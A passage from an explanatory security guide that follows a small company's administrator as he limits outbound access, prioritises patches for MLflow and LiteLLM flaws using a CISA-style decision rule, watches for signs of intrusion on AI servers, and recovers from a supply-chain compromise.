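The intruder could still read anything on Dana's screen, including delivery records, and the outbound rules wouldn't stop them because her notebook already sends its results to the browser. They could also alter her experiments or leave code that runs when she next logs in and receives new credentials. However, they could no longer use the notebook server's secrets to change the arrival times that customers see, and most of those secrets would be useless the next day.

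### The cost to Dana's work

These controls slow Dana's work. For two weeks before enforcing the outbound rules, Owen logs the connections they would have blocked. He finds 14 destinations, including nine sites where Dana's tools download example datasets or fonts. He copies the datasets she uses into Brackwater's storage and adds two more destinations to the permanent list. If he had enforced the rules on the first day, her work would have stopped several times, and she would have had good reason to ask him to switch them off.

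The database copy causes more trouble. In the second week, Dana suspects that one customer's address is wrong and can't check it without the original record. Owen gives her access to the original database for a day, from a machine that isn't connected to her notebooks.

Owen records each exception with a reason, the name of the person who needs it and an expiry date. Access ends automatically on that date unless the person asks again. If the same request comes up three times, he changes the standard setup so that nobody has to ask. A larger team would also need someone to approve requests when Owen is away, because researchers who wait several days for access may start sharing passwords.

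By the end of the month, Dana has asked for five exceptions. Two have led to changes in the standard setup and two have expired. The fifth lets her notebook server download from a weather service, because she thinks rain may explain some of the late vans. It expires on Friday, and she hasn't yet decided whether the forecasts improve the model.

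## Patching, detecting an intrusion and recovering

Brackwater's new limits reduce what an intruder can take, but they don't fix flaws or detect a break-in. Owen still has to decide which updates can't wait for his Monday review, what to watch for between updates, and what to do if he finds a malicious package on a server.

### Which fix comes first

Owen can adapt a rule that CISA (2026) set for US federal agencies in June 2026. The order, BOD 26-04, requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. It bases each deadline on whether outsiders can reach the server over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control of the flawed software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. Agencies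 can leave the mildest flaws until the next major upgrade, but they must fix the worst within three days and carry out a forensic triage, a quick examination of the server for signs of a break-in.

The order doesn't bind Brackwater, but Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that CISA encourages everybody to adopt something similar. Cloud providers that serve the US government must adopt matching rules by 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them.

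Owen keeps CISA's first two questions and changes the others. He asks about logins instead of automation because he can check that himself. He asks about secrets because CISA's measure of impact covers only the flawed program. Under that measure, a flaw that reveals a single reply has partial impact, even if the reply contains credentials for the company's cloud account.

1. Can somebody on the internet connect to the server?
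2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog, or has a credible source reported attacks?
3. Can somebody without an account use the flaw to run code or read secrets?
4. Can the server reach credentials that open another system?

| Yes answers | What Owen does |
|---|---|
| Four | Blocks access at once, installs the fix the same day and looks for signs of a break-in |
| Three | Installs the fix within three days, and looks for a break-in if attackers are already using the flaw |
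| Two or fewer | Leaves it for the Monday review, which installs a release within 13 days |

If he knows of an attack chain, he answers for the whole chain. The LiteLLM flaw that lets an attacker start programs requires a valid key, so the answer to the third question is "no" for that flaw alone, but "yes" on a gateway that also runs the vulnerable version of Starlette.

### The MLflow flaw, day by day

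Owen tries the rule on CVE-2026-64849, the webhook flaw that let strangers read cloud credentials through MLflow.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | MLflow releases version 3.15.0, which contains the fix |
| 2 August | The flaw becomes public |
| 17 August | GitHub publishes the CVE, and attacks begin within hours, according to watchTowr |
| 19 August | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |
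| 2 September | Federal deadline in the catalog |

The attacks followed the publication of the CVE record. News reports date them from the CVE's "assignment", but MITRE's record shows that GitHub had reserved the number on 20 July. When the record was published, the fix, MLflow 3.15.0, had been available for 17 days. Many owners wouldn't have known they needed it, because MLflow's list of releases describes that version by its new features.

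When the flaw became public, a server like Brackwater's, reachable only from the office, would have had two "yes" answers, so the update would have waited until the Monday review on 10 August, a week before the first reported attacks. A server reachable from the internet would have had three "yes" answers and a deadline of 5 August.

The federal deadlines came later. CISA rated the flaw as exploited, easy to automate and partial in impact. For that rating, the CERT/CC table allows 14 days to fix an internal server and three to fix a public one. The catalog's date, which stack.watch (2026) reproduces, matches only the 14-day deadline. Under the table, an agency running MLflow on a public server had until 22 August. If CISA had counted stolen cloud credentials as total control, both kinds of server would have needed a fix within three days and forensic triage.

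Brackwater fell short of the rule. Owen had no Monday review in August, and his server was still running version 3.13.0 when the attacks began. When he eventually updated it, he didn't check whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) reports that watchTowr's evidence came from honeypots, which record attempts but can't show whose credentials were stolen. Owen now goes back through MLflow's webhooks and finds only his own. An intruder could have deleted any they had added, so he also replaces the storage key that the server held in August.

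For its database flaw, LiteLLM similarly advised owners whose gateways had been reachable from an untrusted network to review the database's query history, because installing the update wouldn't reveal whether anyone had already copied the data.

### When no fix exists or the maintainers dispute the flaw

If Owen has no fix to install, he asks the same four questions and applies the deadline to a control of his own, such as switching off a feature, closing a port or revoking a credential. CISA's order also allows for this, since taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. For the MLflow flaw, that would have extended the deadline from three days to 14. It wouldn't have removed an intruder already inside, so Owen still looks for signs of one.

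He writes down each temporary block and checks every Monday whether a fix has appeared. If the maintainers dispute the flaw, he makes the block permanent, because a fix may never come. His network rule for the cloud metadata service, for example, has to stay in place after every LiteLLM update.

A disputed flaw can attract attackers for years, as Ray's did, so Owen gives a researcher's report of attacks as much weight as a catalog entry. If a server gets four "yes" answers and he can't block the attack, he switches the server off. In the meantime, Brackwater's customer-service desk can write its own replies for a day or two.

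### Three break-ins on AI servers

In an August report for Microsoft, Gund and Maniath (2026) reconstruct break-ins on a LiteLLM gateway and two other exposed AI servers. Microsoft is confident that the intruders came in through the LiteLLM gateway itself, and considers that break-in consistent with intruders combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. This doesn't prove that they used both flaws, but it is better evidence of it than two separate KEV entries.

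The intruders first read the gateway's environment variables and sent out anything that looked like a key or password. They had three ways of sending the data, in case one failed. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, after removing miners that other criminals had left. With the stolen database password, they copied the gateway's tables of provider settings and virtual keys. To keep their access, they added their own SSH key for remote login and gave their programs the names of ordinary system services. They also marked files so that they could not be deleted in the normal way.

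The second server ran RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents. The intruders altered it to copy every model provider key entered in its settings, and changed its startup files so the copying resumed after a restart. An owner who suspected a theft and entered a new key would have given the intruders that one too. Microsoft couldn't establish which flaw let the intruders run code. But the intruders had made the server contact an outside address several days earlier, so an alert on that request could have given the owner time to react.

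On the third server, which ran the workflow tool Kestra, the intruders probably bypassed the login through a known flaw and submitted their own workflow. Kestra had access to Docker's control socket, the channel for managing a machine's containers, so the intruders could read the other containers' environment variables. They also installed a miner there and saved later findings in Kestra's data store, where a search for suspicious files could have missed them.

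These cases show which traces the intruders left, but not how common such attacks are, because Microsoft sells detection software and chose the cases.

### Signs to log for

| Sign | What the intruders were doing | Where Owen looks |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway starts a command line, a new Python program or a download tool | Running their own programs | Process log |
| A program reads the gateway's environment variables | Collecting keys and passwords | Process log |
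| An unfamiliar program reads the tables of provider and virtual keys | Copying the gateway's database | Database log |
| A server contacts a bare numeric address, an unusual port or an unfamiliar site | Sending out secrets or testing for a flaw | Outbound proxy and name-lookup logs |
| An SSH key, scheduled job or system service appears | Keeping their access | Nightly comparison with the previous day |
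| An application file differs from the approved image | Altering the program to steal new keys | Nightly hash check |
| A processor is busy while few requests arrive | Mining cryptocurrency | The machine's own measurements |

Microsoft warns that a single sign of intrusion may be an administrator at work, and gives more weight to several together. Owen has most single signs sent to him the next morning, but gets a phone call if one machine shows two within an hour. He also gets a call immediately if the gateway starts a command line, because he would know if he had done it himself.

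The machines send their logs to a separate server, where they can add entries but can't delete them. In October, the attacker who compromised LiteLLM deleted the records of the release jobs, and Owen wants to make that kind of deletion harder at Brackwater.

Logs can also leak secrets. In March, LiteLLM reported that if an owner's custom check returned the whole request, the gateway could write the sender's key into its logs in plain text. Owen wrote Brackwater's checks himself, so he makes sure they return only their result.

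### Why uninstalling the package is not enough

Suppose a malicious LiteLLM release gets past Owen's checks and onto Dana's notebook server. Owen could uninstall it in a minute, but it may have sent out her credentials the first time Python started, and those credentials would still work after he removed it.

The March release could also leave behind programs that pip wouldn't remove, because they aren't part of the package. Integrity360 tells users to look for a background service named like a system monitor, and for the attackers' containers in the part of a Kubernetes cluster reserved for system programs. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

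Advisers disagree about what to do first. Trend Micro told users to delete the package and replace their credentials immediately. Gridinsoft's *LiteLLM Breach May Have Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* recommends isolating the machines before replacing credentials, because an intruder who still has access can steal the new ones, and the RAGFlow case supports this advice.

Temporary build machines are an exception. An intruder cannot remain on a machine that has been deleted, so exposed build credentials can be replaced before the investigation is finished. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company, which makes machine-learning tools, did this within hours.

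### Recovery, in order

1. **Find every affected machine.** Owen searches his package records, build logs, container images and laptops. Dholakia and Jaffer published scripts from LiteLLM's users for searching build logs after the March attack. By default, the scripts stop at 12:44 UTC, well short of the 16:00 limit in LiteLLM's own advice, and report nothing for a build whose log is missing. Owen would extend the search to 16:00 and treat builds without logs as affected until he could rule them out.
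2. **Isolate the machines, but leave them running.** He cuts their network connections and keeps the power on, because switching a machine off erases its memory. He discusses the incident with Dana by phone in case the intruder can read the company chat.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** He copies the memory, disk, package files and logs before deleting anything. He doesn't run Python on the machine, since that could start the malicious program again.
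4. **Replace every credential within reach, and confirm that the old ones fail.** He works from a clean machine and uses his inventory, including credentials that the server could have requested. He then tries each old credential and records that the service refuses it. He also looks for accounts and keys that the intruder may have created, because replacing the stolen ones wouldn't cancel those.
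5. **Rebuild from approved images and lock files.** Integrity360 advises against simply downgrading the package. Owen deletes the whole Python environment, and also clears the package caches and his mirror, so that pip can't reinstall the malicious copy.
6. **Check the models and the registry.** He compares each approved model with its signed hashes and reviews every new version and alias change since the infection. If the intruder had reached the training pipeline, a valid signature would prove little. He would restore a model from before the infection, and Dana would retrain it once they had checked the code and the delivery records.

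CISA's guidance for federal agencies, as Inside Privacy summarises it, sets a similar timetable: two hours to establish the scope, a day to collect evidence and then install critical fixes, and three days to produce a report. It also warns that isolating a machine too early can destroy evidence or alert the intruder. Owen accepts the risk of alerting the intruder, because a program that steals credentials automatically can do more damage while he waits.

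Defenders may have to act before an attack is over. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared on 21 October, about two hours after the malicious release, when LiteLLM's infected container images were still available.

Owen rehearses the procedure one Friday with a harmless package. Replacing the credentials takes nearly three hours, far longer than any other step. One old token still works at the end because he forgot to revoke it after creating its replacement. LiteLLM made the same mistake with its master key, which Jensen and Wang trace to the October attack.

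### How researchers find and report flaws

A bug bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw privately instead of selling it. The huntr programme pays for reports of flaws in machine-learning software, and a report to huntr led MLflow's developers to add their first webhook guard. According to OSV (2026), huntr assigned that flaw's CVE, which appeared on 11 May. If the maintainers are right that version 3.10.0 contained the fix, it had been available for 77 days by then.

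Researchers have less reason to look for flaws that a bounty doesn't cover. LiteLLM says it pays for supply-chain flaws and for flaws that give access to the gateway without an account. Somebody reported its database flaw through the bounty, but neither category covers a chain of flaws that starts from an ordinary account, like Obsidian's.

In a commissioned audit after the March attack, Veria Labs found that LiteLLM's optional signed-token login identified returning users by only the first 20 characters of their tokens. Tokens signed by the same method begin with the same characters, so a forged token could match another user's session. LiteLLM (2026) rated the flaw critical, although the option is off by default.

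AI has made this kind of search much faster. Shriki and a colleague at Wiz used Claude Code to look through LiteLLM's source for places where a user's input could run as code. Their research led to two CVEs, one of which is now in the KEV catalog.

Cycode, which sells an AI code scanner, reports a larger number that is harder to judge. *Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, 2026) describes a run that produced 87 possible flaws, of which the scanner published 38. Cycode's chief technology officer called the result "an existence proof, not a rate". Only one of the 38 is tied to a published CVE, and Smith doesn't say how many MLflow's maintainers have confirmed. Cycode chose an old version to test because it contained that CVE, so later releases may have fixed some of the other flaws. The company had also used the same code while developing the scanner, which makes the test easier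 than one on unfamiliar software.

Some developers have had access to stronger models than the public. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

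### Less time and more updates

That difference matters to Owen because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so they only need a way to exploit it. A model that is good at exploitation therefore shortens the time between a fix and the first attack, even if it finds no new flaws.

Finding vulnerabilities faster also means more updates to test. Suppose Owen can test four updates in his Monday hour and three usually arrive each week. If AI scanners double that to six, he falls behind by two a week and has 26 waiting after three months. Larger companies struggle with this too. According to Verizon's annual breach report, cited by Tenable, organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38% they fixed the year before.

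Users are safer when defenders find flaws first, but only once those users install the fixes. Until then, the extra discoveries give attackers more known flaws to try. The priority rule helps Owen because most of the 26 updates can wait. Removing unused tools helps more, since he never has to update them again.

### Sharing a severe fix privately first

Jensen and colleagues justify LiteLLM's private registry on the grounds that AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack. Customers with access get fixes for the most severe flaws first, so they can update while few outsiders know the flaws exist.

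Everyone else stays exposed during that time and doesn't know which feature to block. The secret may also get out, because an attacker who breaks into one customer's account could compare the private fix with the public version and learn how to attack users who have no fix.

The two best-documented cases only partly support LiteLLM's argument. MLflow's fix was public for 17 days before anyone reported attacks, which began after the CVE appeared. The reported attacks on LiteLLM's database flaw also followed the advisory, although the fix had come out earlier. Undetected attacks may have started sooner, and AI models have improved since, but in both cases the announcement seems to have done more than the fix to prompt the reported attacks.

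For a flaw that affects free users, LiteLLM could release the fix to everyone at once, say clearly that it is urgent, and withhold the technical details for a few days. It nearly did this with its own fix for the Starlette login bypass, releasing fixed versions and updating its hosted service before publishing the notice. Sharing a fix privately is easier to defend when only enterprise customers run the affected code, as with the critical flaw that LiteLLM began fixing privately on 6 October. Even then, the private period should end as soon as attacks begin.

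Brackwater uses the free version of LiteLLM, so Owen would be among the last to hear about a flaw disclosed to the registry first. Until the public release, he would have to rely on the gateway's network rules and his spending limits with the model providers. He checks and finds that one provider's account has no limit, so he sets one of $200 a month.
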